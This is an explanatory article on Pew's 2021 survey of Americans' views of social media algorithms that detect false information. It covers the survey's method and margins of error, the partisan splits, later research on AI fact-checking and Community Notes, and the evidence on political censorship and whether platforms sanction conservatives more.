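# Pew's 2022 survey on social media algorithms that look for false information

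## What did the survey ask, and of whom?

Social media companies use computer programs to search their sites for false information. In the first week of November 2021, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked US adults what they thought of this practice. The results are in the third chapter of *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), by Rainie, Funk and colleagues, a report on Americans' views of six technologies.

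Four people signed the report: Lee Rainie, then Pew's director of internet and technology research; Cary Funk, then its director of science and society research; and two associate directors, Monica Anderson and Alec Tyson. The chapter has no separate byline. The acknowledgements list twelve primary researchers, including these four. They also list nine outside specialists, mostly in AI and bioethics, who talked with Pew while it drafted the questions.

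Three of the six technologies would change what human beings can do: brain implants, gene editing of embryos and powered exoskeletons. The other three are uses of AI. Rainie and colleagues chose police use of facial recognition because police reform had been a major subject of debate since the killing of George Floyd in May 2020, and driverless cars because companies were already testing them on public roads. They chose the search for false information because most American adults use social media, and because people worry both about made-up information and about how efforts against it might affect freedom of information. Pew treated this last use as already established, asking whether it *has been* good for society, while it asked whether facial recognition and driverless cars *would be*.

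Pew deliberately limited each set of questions to one specific use, so the answers are only indirect evidence of what people think about the programs that rank a news feed, choose advertisements or detect hate speech. But the same companies run all of these programs, and respondents may not have distinguished between them.

### How platforms looked for false information in 2021

The programs were mostly used alongside human fact-checkers, not to determine on their own whether a post was true. Facebook described its version in a series of posts, and Pew's chapter links to one of them.

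Fact-checkers could take hours or even days to check a single claim, as Lyons, a Facebook product manager, wrote in the company's *Hard Questions* series (2018). There were never enough of them to check every claim, so Facebook used programs to choose what they should look at. The programs treated reports from users, and comments expressing disbelief, as signs that a story needed checking. In the US, Facebook also trained the programs on articles that fact-checkers had already reviewed. Facebook's *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify False Claims Faster* (2019) adds another signal, which is whether the page sharing a post had spread false information before.

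An independent fact-checker then rated the claim, and the programs searched for the same claim elsewhere. This is difficult because people crop, blur and screenshot pictures and reword the captions. Facebook's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) describes an image-matching program, SimSearchNet++, that could recognise a picture despite such changes. It also describes language tools meant to recognise that "masks are dangerous" and "face coverings are not safe" make the same claim. Close copies got a warning label automatically. Looser variants went back to a fact-checker, since two posts can look much alike and claim very different things. Facebook was describing its own product, and it called its image matching highly precise without giving an error rate. Between 1 March and election day in 2020, the company showed warnings on more than 180 million pieces of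 content that people in the US viewed.

Content moderation is what a platform does about posts it objects to. Facebook's *Taking action to combat COVID-19 vaccine misinformation* (2021), from the July before Pew's survey, describes the options. If a fact-checker rated a post false, Facebook labelled it and showed it to fewer people; Lyons had earlier put the loss of future views at over 80% on average. Facebook removed posts only for false claims that might contribute to imminent physical harm, using a list of forbidden claims, such as the theory that COVID vaccines make people magnetic. It also temporarily showed some posts to fewer people while they waited for a fact-checker to review them.

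All of this is now out of date, at least in the US. In an April 2025 notice, *How fact-checking works*, Facebook's parent company Meta announced that it was ending its US fact-checking programme and moving to Community Notes, in which users write and rate the corrections.

### What respondents read

Before the first question, respondents read in a short introduction that a computer program can learn to pick out patterns by going through large amounts of information. They also read that social media companies widely use such programs, known as algorithms, to find false information about important topics on their sites.

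The introduction left out the fact-checkers and what happens to a post once a program has found it. One respondent might have pictured a program that deletes posts on its own, while another answering the same questions pictured one that passes doubtful posts to a person. The choice between people and programs as judges of what is false comes up only in the eleventh question, after the ones about censorship and confidence in the companies.

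There were thirteen questions, which Pew labelled SMALG1 to SMALG13. They are on pages 139–142 of the report's PDF.

| Question | Subject | Was "not sure" an option? |
|---|---|---|
| SMALG1 | How much the respondent had heard or read about these programs | No |
| SMALG2 | Whether their widespread use has been a good or a bad idea for society | Yes |
| SMALG3 | Whether the respondent had ever seen information flagged or labelled as false (internet users only) | No |
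| SMALG4 | Whether the programs are causing four things: wrongful removal of news and information, censorship of political viewpoints, easier access to trustworthy information, more meaningful conversations | No |
| SMALG5 | How much control users have over what they see | Yes |
| SMALG6 | Whether companies should put quick decisions or accurate ones first | No |
| SMALG7 | Confidence that companies will use the programs appropriately | No |
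| SMALG8 | Whether the greater worry is too much government regulation or too little | No |
| SMALG9 | How large a role government agencies, the companies and users should have in setting standards | No |
| SMALG10 | How important it is to include people of different genders, racial and ethnic groups and political viewpoints when creating the programs | No |
| SMALG11 | Whether people, programs or a mix of both should decide what is false | Yes |
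| SMALG12 | Whether programs do a better or a worse job than humans | Yes |
| SMALG13 | Whether similar programs should make final decisions on mortgages, medical treatment, job interviews and parole | Yes |

Six of the opinion questions, including the one on censorship, are therefore forced choices, so people without a view had to pick a side or skip the question.

Pew randomized the order of the three AI topics for each respondent, so that any mood created by the questions about police cameras or driverless cars would not affect everyone's answers about social media. Pew also shuffled the items within several questions, including the four effects in SMALG4.

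The published questionnaire puts a set of general questions about AI before all three topics. Among other things, it asks whether AI can make fair decisions in complex situations and how people would feel about programs that could know their thoughts. Some of these questions may have influenced later answers, and shuffling the topics could not correct for that. Because every respondent got the general questions, the survey has no comparison group that would show whether they had an effect.

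### Who answered

The respondents belong to Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing group of adults who have agreed to take surveys regularly. Only people whom Pew selects at random can join, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*. Up to 2017 Pew found them by dialling random telephone numbers. Since 2018 it has drawn random addresses from the US Postal Service's list and invited the adult with the next birthday in each household. About three-quarters of the members active in November 2021 had been recruited from the address list.

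Panel members took the survey online, in English or Spanish, and Pew supplied a tablet and a connection to those without internet at home. Of the 11,492 members, 10,260 (89%) answered between 1 and 7 November 2021.

That figure overstates the response, because it counts only people who were already on the panel. Rainie and colleagues also give a cumulative rate of 3%, which goes back to the first contact and is the product of four rates. Only 12% of the people Pew originally approached answered a recruitment survey. Of those it then invited, 69% joined the panel. By November 2021, 42% of the joiners were still active, and 89% of those answered this survey.

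A rate that low does not by itself make the results wrong, but it does harm if the missing 97 think differently about the subject and nothing corrects for the difference. Pew corrects by weighting, which counts some respondents more and others less until the sample resembles the adult population. The targets include age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, region, religion, voter registration, volunteering, internet use and party. Pew groups independents with the party they lean towards. On that definition, Republicans were 47% of the people who answered, and weighting reduced their share to 42%.

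Pew had tested the accuracy of randomly recruited panels a few months earlier. Its *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares surveys from June and July 2021 with 28 facts that the government measures well, such as voter turnout and people's health and work. The three randomly recruited panels in the test, including the American Trends Panel, missed the true figure by an average of 2.6 percentage points, while samples of online volunteers missed by an average of 5.8.

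So the 3% is less alarming than it looks. But all three panels shared one large error, overstating turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points even after weighting. People who are active in politics are more willing to join panels and stay on them, and they are probably also more likely to have made up their minds about a political dispute like this one. And no one can check a panel's findings on opinions about algorithms against government records.

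### Half the sample

Pew split its 10,260 respondents at random into two groups, which kept the questionnaire to a manageable length. One group answered questions about three AI topics, and the other answered questions about three human enhancement topics. Only the AI group, 5,153 people, answered the social media questions in the table.

Coverage often misses this split. eMarketer's *Attitudes Toward Whether Social Media Companies' AI Can Find False Information* (2022), for instance, charts the answers to SMALG12 and gives the base as 10,260 adults. The mistake is easy to make because the web version of the chapter, Pew Research Center's *Mixed views about social media companies using algorithms to find false information*, doesn't mention the split in its text. The full report mentions it in notes under the charts of its opening overview, in the methodology, and in the questionnaire, which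 gives the figure of 5,153.

A random half of a national sample is still a national sample, so its percentages, including the 38%, are still estimates for all adults, though less precise than estimates from the full sample would be.

### How far chance could move the figures

The usual measure of that precision is the margin of sampling error, the range around a figure that is expected to contain the true figure 95% of the time, counting only error from chance in who was sampled. Rainie and colleagues put it at 1.6 percentage points either way for all 10,260 respondents. For the half sample, it is 2.3 points.

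The margin of error is 2.3 points, whereas a simple random sample of 5,153 people would have a margin of about 1.4 points. The difference comes from weighting. When some people count for much more than others, a few unusual individuals can shift the overall result. A simple random sample of about 1,815 people would have the same 2.3-point margin, so that is the effective sample size and the number to use in further calculations.

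Take the question of whether the algorithms have been good for society. "Good idea" got 38% and "bad idea" 31%, a lead of 7 points. It is tempting to compare the 7 with the 2.3 and stop there, but the 2.3 applies to each percentage separately. A lead needs a larger margin of its own, as Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election* polls explains, because a sample that happens to contain too many people from one side will probably contain too few from the other. The formula uses both shares and the lead between them:

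1.96 × √((0.38 + 0.31 − 0.07²) / 1,815) ≈ 0.038

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% range. The margin is about 3.8 points, so the true lead is plausibly between 3 and 11 points. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a lead of 7, and this conclusion holds despite rounding, since the unrounded lead must be at least 6. Pew's rule of thumb, which is to double the ordinary margin, gives 4.6 points and leads to the same conclusion. The rule is a little too strict here because it suits questions with only two answers, and 30% of respondents chose "not sure".

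Smaller groups have wider margins of error. Within the half sample, the margin is 3.3 points for Republicans and 3.2 for Democrats. Combining the two (the square root of 3.3² + 3.2²) gives about 4.6 points, so the parties must differ by roughly that much on a question before the gap is worth taking seriously. For adults under 30, and for Black and Hispanic adults, the margin on a single percentage is about 7 points. A difference of five or six points between young people and everyone else may therefore be only sampling error.

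## Do Americans think these algorithms are good for society?

More Americans thought these algorithms were good for society than bad, but neither group was a majority. In November 2021, 38% of US adults called their widespread use a good idea for society, 31% called it a bad idea and 30% were not sure. The same 5,153 people judged each use of AI separately and had clearer views on the other two in the survey. Rainie and colleagues report that 46% called police use of facial recognition a good idea and 27% called it a bad idea, while 26% called driverless cars a good idea and 44% called them a bad idea.

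The table gives the percentages for the groups that differed most.

| Group | Good idea | Bad idea | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 38 | 31 | 30 |
| Republicans | 22 | 49 | 29 |
| Democrats | 53 | 18 | 29 |
| High school or less | 32 | 32 | 36 |
| Some college | 37 | 33 | 29 |
| College graduates | 42 | 33 | 24 |
| Postgraduates | 50 | 24 | 25 |
| Had heard a lot about the programs | 40 | 47 | 12 |
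| Had heard a little | 43 | 30 | 27 |
| Had heard nothing | 26 | 18 | 55 |

In each party, 29% were unsure. Among the rest, Democrats leaned toward "good idea" about as much as Republicans leaned toward "bad idea", so the national lead for "good idea" depends partly on how many people belong to each party. After weighting, Democrats were 51% of the sample and Republicans 42%. If the parties were equal in size and their members gave the same answers, the lead would shrink from seven points to about four, which is roughly its margin of error.

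About a third of Americans at each education level up to a bachelor's degree said "bad idea", but the share saying "good idea" rose with education from 32% to 42%, as fewer people were unsure. Postgraduates were less opposed, and half of them said "good idea". Party may explain some of this difference, since Americans with postgraduate degrees lean Democratic, but Rainie and colleagues don't break education down within each party. Age mattered little. Among adults under 30, 43% said "good idea", compared with 36% of those 65 and over, a difference that could be due to chance.

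### What people had heard and seen

Among adults, 24% had heard or read a lot about the programs, 51% a little and 24% nothing at all. Opposition rose with awareness, from 18% among people who had heard nothing to 47% among those who had heard a lot. Learning more about the programs may make people like them less, but this pattern alone doesn't establish that.

But Pew surveyed each person only once, so it did not track whether people's views changed as they learned more. The causation could run the other way, because someone who already distrusts Facebook has a reason to read about how it polices posts. People who follow politics closely may also both hear more about the programs and hold firmer views. Respondents rated their own awareness, and someone can hear a lot of politicians complain about the programs without learning how they work.

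The decline in support as awareness rises also looks less steady when people who were not sure are excluded. Among those who gave an opinion, 59% of people who had heard nothing about the programs called them a good idea, as did 59% of those who had heard a little and 46% of those who had heard a lot. People who had heard a little were more likely to have an opinion than those who had heard nothing, but their opinions were no more negative. Only the quarter who had heard a lot leaned against the programs.

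That quarter may contain a larger share of Republicans, but party is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If party alone explained the result, with members of the group splitting exactly as their parties did overall, Republicans would have to be about two-thirds of those in the group with an opinion, compared with about 45% in the whole sample. Rainie and colleagues don't give the actual share. To find out whether information changes minds, a pollster would have to explain the programs to a random half of respondents and compare the two halves, or survey the same people again later.

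In the survey, 74% of social media users, or 61% of all adults, said they had seen information flagged or labelled as false. Pew Research Center presents these labels as an effect of the algorithms, but the question did not mention computer programs, and many of Facebook's labels followed a fact-checker's ruling. Labels are also the most visible part of content moderation, since users would rarely know that a company had removed a stranger's post or shown it to fewer people. The chapter does not compare people who had seen a label with those who hadn't on whether they thought the algorithms were good or bad for society.

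Pew compared opinions of the programs by how much control people think users have over what they see on social media. Of all adults, 33% said users have no control, 48% said a little and 10% said a lot. Among those who said "no control", 41% called the programs a bad idea, against 30% of those who said "a little" and 20% of those who said "a lot". People who feel powerless may resent another change that a company makes to their feed, or people who dislike social media companies may answer both questions negatively.

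### People or programs?

Most adults (57%) said a mix of people and computer programs should decide what is false, while 21% said mostly people, 6% said mostly programs, and 14% were not sure. A mix, which Facebook was already using, could mean that a company's staff check every post a program picks out or only one in a thousand.

Americans were much less certain whether programs or humans do the job better. In the survey, 19% said programs do better and 22% said they do worse, a gap about the size of its margin of error. Another 25% said they do about the same job, and the largest group, 32%, was not sure. Among people who had heard a lot about the programs, 33% said the programs do a worse job, compared with 14% of those who had heard nothing.

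Only 6% wanted programs to make most of the decisions, so at least two-thirds of the people who rated programs above humans did not want this. The two views are consistent, because a program might do better than a person while the two together do better than either. It is hard to know what respondents meant by "a better job", which could be finding more false posts, finding them sooner or making fewer mistakes.

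"Humans" is also a vague term, and it seems to matter which humans decide. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 93 American Facebook users recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online jobs. Each participant saw four real Facebook posts, drawn at random from nine contentious ones that might count as incitement to violence, hate speech or false information. Each post came with an invented decision to take it down or leave it up. The researchers attributed one decision to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of ordinary users, in random order. Participants then rated each process on five criteria, including whether it could be trusted and whether Facebook should keep using it. The ratings added up to a legitimacy score with a range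 of 20 points.

Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 higher than juries. Algorithms scored 0.8 points lower than contractors, but that difference could easily be chance in such a small sample. Agreement with the decision had a much larger effect than any of these differences. Moving from complete disagreement to complete agreement raised the score by about 7.4 points, regardless of who had supposedly made the decision.

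This fits Pew's near tie between programs and humans, if respondents were picturing ordinary staff. If Pew had asked about experts, programs might well have been rated worse. When Pan and colleagues asked participants to compare all four processes, 51% picked the algorithm as the most impartial, but 34% picked it as the least trustworthy, so people can think a machine is unbiased and still not want it to judge. Apart from its sample, the study's main weakness is that it did not test a combination of people and programs, which most Americans wanted.

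Algorithms rated lower in a much larger experiment, *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 3,000 Americans in the summer of 2023. Participants rated the legitimacy of various hypothetical decision-makers. They were told to suppose that they disagreed with the decision, because legitimacy matters most when people don't get the outcome they wanted. On a seven-point scale, experts in the relevant subject averaged 4.2, "a computer algorithm" about 3.0, and a coin flip 2.8. Republicans and Democrats differed over the experts but not much over the algorithm. Again, the algorithm was described as acting alone, and participants saw no actual decisions that might have shown how well it did the job.

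### AI that writes the fact-check

Besides picking out doubtful posts, AI systems now write some of the Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Users' ratings still determine which notes appear, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains. This is one version of the mix 57% of Pew's respondents wanted.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI note-writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes, all labelled as AI-written, with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. They used more than 108,000 user ratings of how helpful the notes were, which is not quite the same as how accurate they were. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human ones. The advantage was nearly as large among left-leaning raters, but in Li and Bakker's model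 it was only about one point among right-leaning raters. X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13% against 18%), though they usually arrived later and so had less time to collect ratings.

*Fact-check?* (2026) cites a test of the accuracy of Grok, X's chatbot, on 188 posts. Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time. This result roughly matches the view of the quarter of Pew's respondents who chose "about the same job" in 2021, although they were thinking of much simpler programs.

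Republicans, who were negative in Pew's survey, seem fairly willing to use newer AI fact-checking tools. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks from the chatbots Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, showed 1,450 Republicans a set of invented posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Labels credited to AI reduced reactions, reposts and comments on the false posts more reliably than labels credited to independent fact-checkers. Across all types of label, however, engagement with misleading posts fell by only 1.8 percentage points from a baseline of 57.5%.

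None of this measures whether Americans approve of these algorithms, since a person can ask Grok about a post and still object to a company using AI to search everyone's posts. Glauser (2026) notes in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that far less is known about public views of AI fact-checking than about public views of fact-checking by experts and juries of users.

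### Speed, design and final decisions

If a company uses a program to find false information and acts quickly on weak evidence, it will act against more true posts, but if it waits for better evidence, false posts will stay up longer. Asked which they would rather risk, 69% of people in Pew's survey preferred accurate decisions, "even if some false information stays up" for longer, and 28% preferred quick decisions, even if they mistakenly remove some accurate information.

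Majorities in both parties preferred accuracy over acting fast and accepting errors. Republicans did so by 79% to 18%, and even Democrats, who mostly approved of the programs, did so by 60% to 38%. Women were more willing than men to put speed first (32% against 24%), and Black adults were more willing than White adults (41% against 24%).

The questionnaire may have made the majority larger. A few minutes earlier, respondents had answered a question about whether the programs were causing news to be wrongly removed, which could have made them think more about that mistake. The survey also offered a starker choice than companies face. Facebook, for example, placed temporary limits on doubtful posts, which was quick and did less damage than removal if a post turned out to be true.

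About two-thirds of people also said it was extremely or very important for the companies to include people of different races and ethnicities (67%), political views (65%) and genders (63%) when creating the programs. Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to say this about race and ethnicity (77% against 55%) and gender (73% against 52%). The parties nearly agreed about political views (67% against 63%), and that difference could be due to chance. Pew did not specify what including these people would involve, so a respondent could have been thinking of either hiring more conservative engineers or asking conservatives to test a finished program.

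Finally, Pew asked about using similar programs to make final decisions elsewhere, and majorities opposed all four suggestions:

| Final decision | Oppose | Favour | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patients should get a medical treatment | 70 | 12 | 17 |
| Who is a good candidate for parole | 64 | 13 | 23 |
| Which job applicants get a further interview | 60 | 18 | 21 |
| Who should be approved for a mortgage | 56 | 21 | 22 |

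Black and Hispanic adults were somewhat more likely than White adults to favour programs for decisions on treatment, parole and interviews. Pew did not ask why, but one reason may be the hope that a program would discriminate less than a person, as supporters of such systems argue. The word "final" probably explains much of the opposition. It rules out the human check that most people wanted on social media, so these answers are more comparable to the 6% who would let programs make most decisions about false information than to the 38% who thought the programs a good idea. They don't show that people would object to a doctor or a parole board using a program for advice.

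### Has opinion changed since 2021?

Pew does not appear to have asked the good-or-bad question again by November 2026. It has repeated a general question from the same survey about whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when the share jumped from 38% to 52% and chatbots such as ChatGPT became widely known.

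Approval of the algorithms has not necessarily fallen as well, because the general question about AI was a poor guide to opinion of them even in 2021. That year, 37% of people were more concerned than excited about AI and 18% were more excited than concerned, yet more people called the social media programs a good idea than a bad one. Someone can worry about AI taking jobs and still be glad that a program looks for false information.

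The answers to the two questions differ even more by party. On the general question in 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, a gap of 14 points. The gap in calling the algorithms a bad idea was 31 points. By June 2025 the general gap had shrunk to one point, with Republicans at 50% and Democrats at 51%, according to Pew's figures in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). There is no evidence that the parties now agree about the algorithms too, as the general trend would imply if used as a substitute.

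The wording also changed. In 2021, Pew explained that AI programs "learn tasks that humans typically do" before asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs". In 2026, it asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)" without an explanation (Pew Research Center, 2026). This is probably a minor problem compared with the difference in subject.

A February 2026 question about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years is closer in form to the 2021 question. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports that only 16% of adults expected the effect to be positive, while 40% expected it to be negative. This question was also about AI in general, and people had to make a forecast, whereas in 2021 they judged something companies were already doing. Even if Pew repeated the 2021 question exactly, people would now be judging something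 different, because Meta has replaced its American fact-checkers with Community Notes.

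## Why do most Americans see political censorship, and Republicans most of all?

In November 2021, 70% of US adults said the search for false information was leading to the censorship of political viewpoints on social media, nearly twice the share who called the programs a good idea. Pew asked whether each of four possible effects, two bad and two good, was definitely happening, probably happening, probably not happening or definitely not happening. The table gives the percentages who said "happening", as Rainie and colleagues report them; rounding makes some totals differ by a point from the sum of their parts.

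| Effect of the programs | Definitely | Probably | Total | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship of political viewpoints | 36 | 34 | 70 | 86 | 58 |
| Wrongful removal of news and information | 29 | 39 | 69 | 83 | 57 |
| Trustworthy information easier to find | 10 | 30 | 40 | 26 | 52 |
| More meaningful conversations | 7 | 28 | 35 | 24 | 43 |

Most people believed in both harms and in neither benefit, so the 70% doesn't come from a habit of agreeing with whatever a survey suggests. It may partly reflect a general dislike of social media companies, which would produce the same pattern even if people had no particular beliefs about the programs.

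The party gaps range from 19 to 28 points, far more than the about 4.6 points that chance could produce. But most Democrats saw censorship too, so an explanation that applies only to Republicans is incomplete.

### What did "censored" mean?

Pew did not say whose viewpoints it meant. Removing a post presumably counts as censorship, but Pew did not say whether labelling a post or showing it to fewer people does too.

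People treat these actions very differently when researchers ask about each one separately. In *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2022) had Mechanical Turk workers judge 368 news articles, many of them from unreliable sites or flagged by Facebook's own programs as worth checking. Each article got 54 ratings, 18 each from liberals, conservatives and others. After passing a quiz on what the actions meant and searching for evidence about the article, raters said whether platforms should label it, show it to fewer people or remove it. Labeling had majority support for the most articles, and removal for the fewest. Raters often disagreed even about labels, with between 30% and 70% wanting one on 146 of the articles. Pew's single word covered all three actions, so the 70% can't be read as the share who think companies delete political posts.

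Many people who saw censorship didn't condemn the programs. Only 31% of adults called them a bad idea, so at least 39% said political viewpoints were being censored but didn't call the programs a bad idea. Among Democrats, 53% said the programs were a good idea and 58% said they led to censorship, so at least 11% must have said both. Some of them may have thought that a platform should suppress certain political views, such as racist ones. Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Technology Companies*, from 2018, cautions that Americans don't find it inherently objectionable for platforms to regulate some kinds of speech. It notes that in 2017, 53% had said that feeling welcome and safe online mattered more than being able to speak freely.

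Other respondents probably understood "censorship" in a legal sense. The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from restricting speech, but it does not stop a private company from restricting speech on its own site. Goldberg (2026) found in *Free Speech Online* that fewer than half of Americans know the amendment doesn't apply to social media companies, and that people who understand the distinction are far less likely to want free-speech protections extended to social media. Pew similarly found that 58% of adults knew that the Constitution protects the press from government interference, but only 33% knew that it gives no such protection against private companies (Noveck, 2026, *Americans value press freedom, but new surveys show support for restrictions*). Someone who thinks the First Amendment binds Facebook could regard any removal of a political post as a violation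 of rights, even if the fact-check behind it was accurate.

### How many people were guessing?

Pew's question on censorship had no "not sure" option, and only 1% of respondents skipped it. When Pew asked whether the programs were good for society, it did offer that option, and 30% chose it. The contrast is sharpest among people who had heard nothing about the programs, 55% of whom weren't sure whether the programs were good or bad, yet about six in ten of whom said that news and information were being wrongly removed.

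People do answer questions they know nothing about. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, Bishop, Oldendick and colleagues (1980) asked residents of the Cincinnati area about repealing a nonexistent "1975 Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion. But a "no opinion" option also gives people who have a view a way to avoid working it out. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) found that answers were no less consistent over time when pollsters left the option out. So subtracting the 30% from the 70% would not give the real figure.

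Suppose everyone who was unsure about the programs' value also had no idea about censorship and guessed at random. Their guesses would add 15 points to "happening" and 15 to "not happening". Among the remaining 70% of adults, nearly four in five (about 55 of the 70 points) would have said "happening". Random guessing pulls a result towards 50%, so it would have made the belief in censorship look less common than it was among people with a view. It would also have narrowed the gap between the parties.

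The theory that unsure people guessed at random doesn't fit Republicans, however. Among Republicans, 29% were unsure whether the programs were good or bad. If half of them had picked "not happening", they would make up 14.5% of Republicans, but only about 14% of Republicans gave any answer other than "happening". Nearly every Republican with a view on the programs would then have had to answer "happening", including the 22% who called them a good idea. It is much more likely that unsure Republicans heavily favored "happening", because they already had an opinion of the companies even if they knew little about the programs.

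The forced choice therefore casts more doubt on what the answers mean than on the size of the party gap. Many of the 70% may have applied their general opinion of social media companies to programs they had barely heard of. The 36% who said "definitely" are a safer estimate of firm belief, though some of them may never have looked into the programs.

### An older belief

Pew had been asking about censorship since 2018, in a separate series that doesn't mention computer programs or false information. The question, in the wording that Pew Research Center (2024) published, is how likely it is that social media sites "intentionally censor political viewpoints that they find objectionable". These are the percentages who said very or somewhat likely, from Anderson (2024), in *Americans' Views of Technology Companies*:

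| Survey | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2018 | 72 | 85 | 62 | 23 |
| June 2020 | 73 | 90 | 59 | 31 |
| April–May 2022 | 77 | 92 | 66 | 26 |
| February 2024 | 83 | 93 | 74 | 19 |

The series is about companies that suppress views on purpose because they dislike them, while the 2021 question was about a possibly accidental consequence of looking for false information. The 2021 figure of 70% is slightly below the series figures from 2020 and 2022, although one would expect fewer people to believe in deliberate censorship. The wordings differ too much for an exact comparison, but respondents don't seem to have distinguished much between a company that censors on purpose and a program that censors by mistake.

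The series also shows that the belief was widespread well before the most famous disputes. In May 2020 Twitter labelled some of President Trump's tweets as misleading, and his supporters accused it of censoring conservatives. Pew surveyed people the following month, and Axios' *Most Americans think social media platforms censor political viewpoints* (2020) presented the result as a sign that an argument of the right had become mainstream. It had been mainstream since at least 2018, when the overall figure was only one point lower. Republicans did become more certain. The share who said "very likely" rose from 54% in 2018 to 60% in 2020 and 68% in 2022, before levelling off at 66%.

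The increase since 2022 has come from Democrats, among whom the share who see political censorship rose from 66% to 74% in less than two years. Elon Musk bought Twitter in that period, and some Democrats may have started to worry about censorship of their own side. Anderson's other figures give this only limited support. The share of Democrats who said major technology companies favour conservatives over liberals rose from 16% in 2018 to 25% in 2024, but only three points of that rise came after 2022. Half of Democrats still said the companies treat both sides equally, while 71% of Republicans said the companies favour liberals. Republicans who see censorship are therefore probably thinking of conservative views, but it is much harder to tell which views Democrats have in mind.

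Pew returned to the subject in September 2026 with *How Americans think about news censorship in the U.S.* (Eddy, Matsa and colleagues, 2026), which found that substantial shares of adults think the government, news organisations and social media companies intentionally keep news from the public. That question is about news rather than political viewpoints, so it can't extend the series to 2026.

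Suspicion of the companies may have eased a little since then. St. Aubin (2026), in *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much*, reports that 69% of adults said in June 2026 that social media companies have too much political power, down from 78% in February 2024. Republicans and Democrats largely agreed by then, according to the local news report *Most Americans say social media companies have too much political power* (2026). In 2020 they had been 19 points apart. These figures are about power rather than censorship, but it would be rash to assume that the 83% has kept rising.

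### Do platforms punish conservatives more?

Conservatives who thought that Twitter was suspending more people on the right in 2020 were correct. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) followed 9,000 politically active users during that year's presidential election and found that Twitter was substantially more likely to suspend those who appeared to support Trump. Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* gives the difference as 4.4 times.

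But the pro-Trump users also shared many more links to low-quality news sites. If one side spreads more false information, a platform that penalises it neutrally will still penalise that side more often. The comparison depends on who decides which sites are low-quality, and a conservative has good reason to be wary of a list that journalists or academics drew up. Mosleh and colleagues therefore also used ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and from groups made up only of Republicans, and the difference in sharing remained. They found similar patterns in other data collected from 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. *Misinformation is a problem for political extremes, more so for conservatives*, a separate study, also links conservatism with sharing more misinformation, though liberals exposed to hardline liberal content saw more of it too.

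Reason, a libertarian magazine, cited the Nature paper to dispute a claim by JD Vance, then a candidate for vice president, that political bias explained the disparity. MIT Sloan (2024), where some of the researchers work, said that unequal sanctions are not evidence of biased policies. That is right, but they aren't evidence of fair policies either. If Republicans shared four false posts for every one that Democrats shared, and a company acted on 10% of the Democrats' false posts and 12% of the Republicans', Republicans would get 4.8 times as many penalties. Most of that gap would come from sharing, but the company would still be biased. To detect the bias, a researcher would need to know which false posts the company let through, and companies rarely give outsiders that information. Mosleh and colleagues also rated websites rather than individual posts, and Twitter suspended people for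 many reasons besides false information.

Community Notes is a useful comparison because X's users, not the company or its fact-checkers, choose which posts to correct. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that users had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. A note needs approval from people who usually disagree, so left-leaning users can't easily produce this gap by themselves. The researchers also found no meaningful overrepresentation of Republicans that could explain the gap.

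This makes it hard to blame the whole imbalance on liberal employees or fact-checkers. But users choose which posts to write notes about, and they probably pay most attention to widely seen posts. If Republican posts had a larger audience on X, they might attract more notes without being false more often. The study also covers only X's users, so it can't rule out bias among Facebook's staff, or among Twitter's in 2020.

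### The case that the platforms were biased

The best evidence for bias comes from particular decisions. In October 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, the *New York Post* published a story based on the contents of a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Twitter blocked links to the story, and Facebook temporarily showed it to fewer people while waiting for a fact-checker to review it. In a letter to the House Judiciary Committee in August 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that Facebook should not have limited the story's reach. He also wrote that officials in the Biden administration had pressed the company for months in 2021 to remove some posts about COVID-19.

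The Biden administration was pressing platforms to remove content in the same year as Pew's survey. This became a central Republican grievance, and in January 2025 Trump signed an executive order against what he called federal censorship. Calvert (2025), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, says the order criticized the Biden administration for pressing platforms to remove conservative-leaning content. Meta had already relaxed its rules, which could be an admission that the old ones were unfair or an attempt to make peace with the incoming president.

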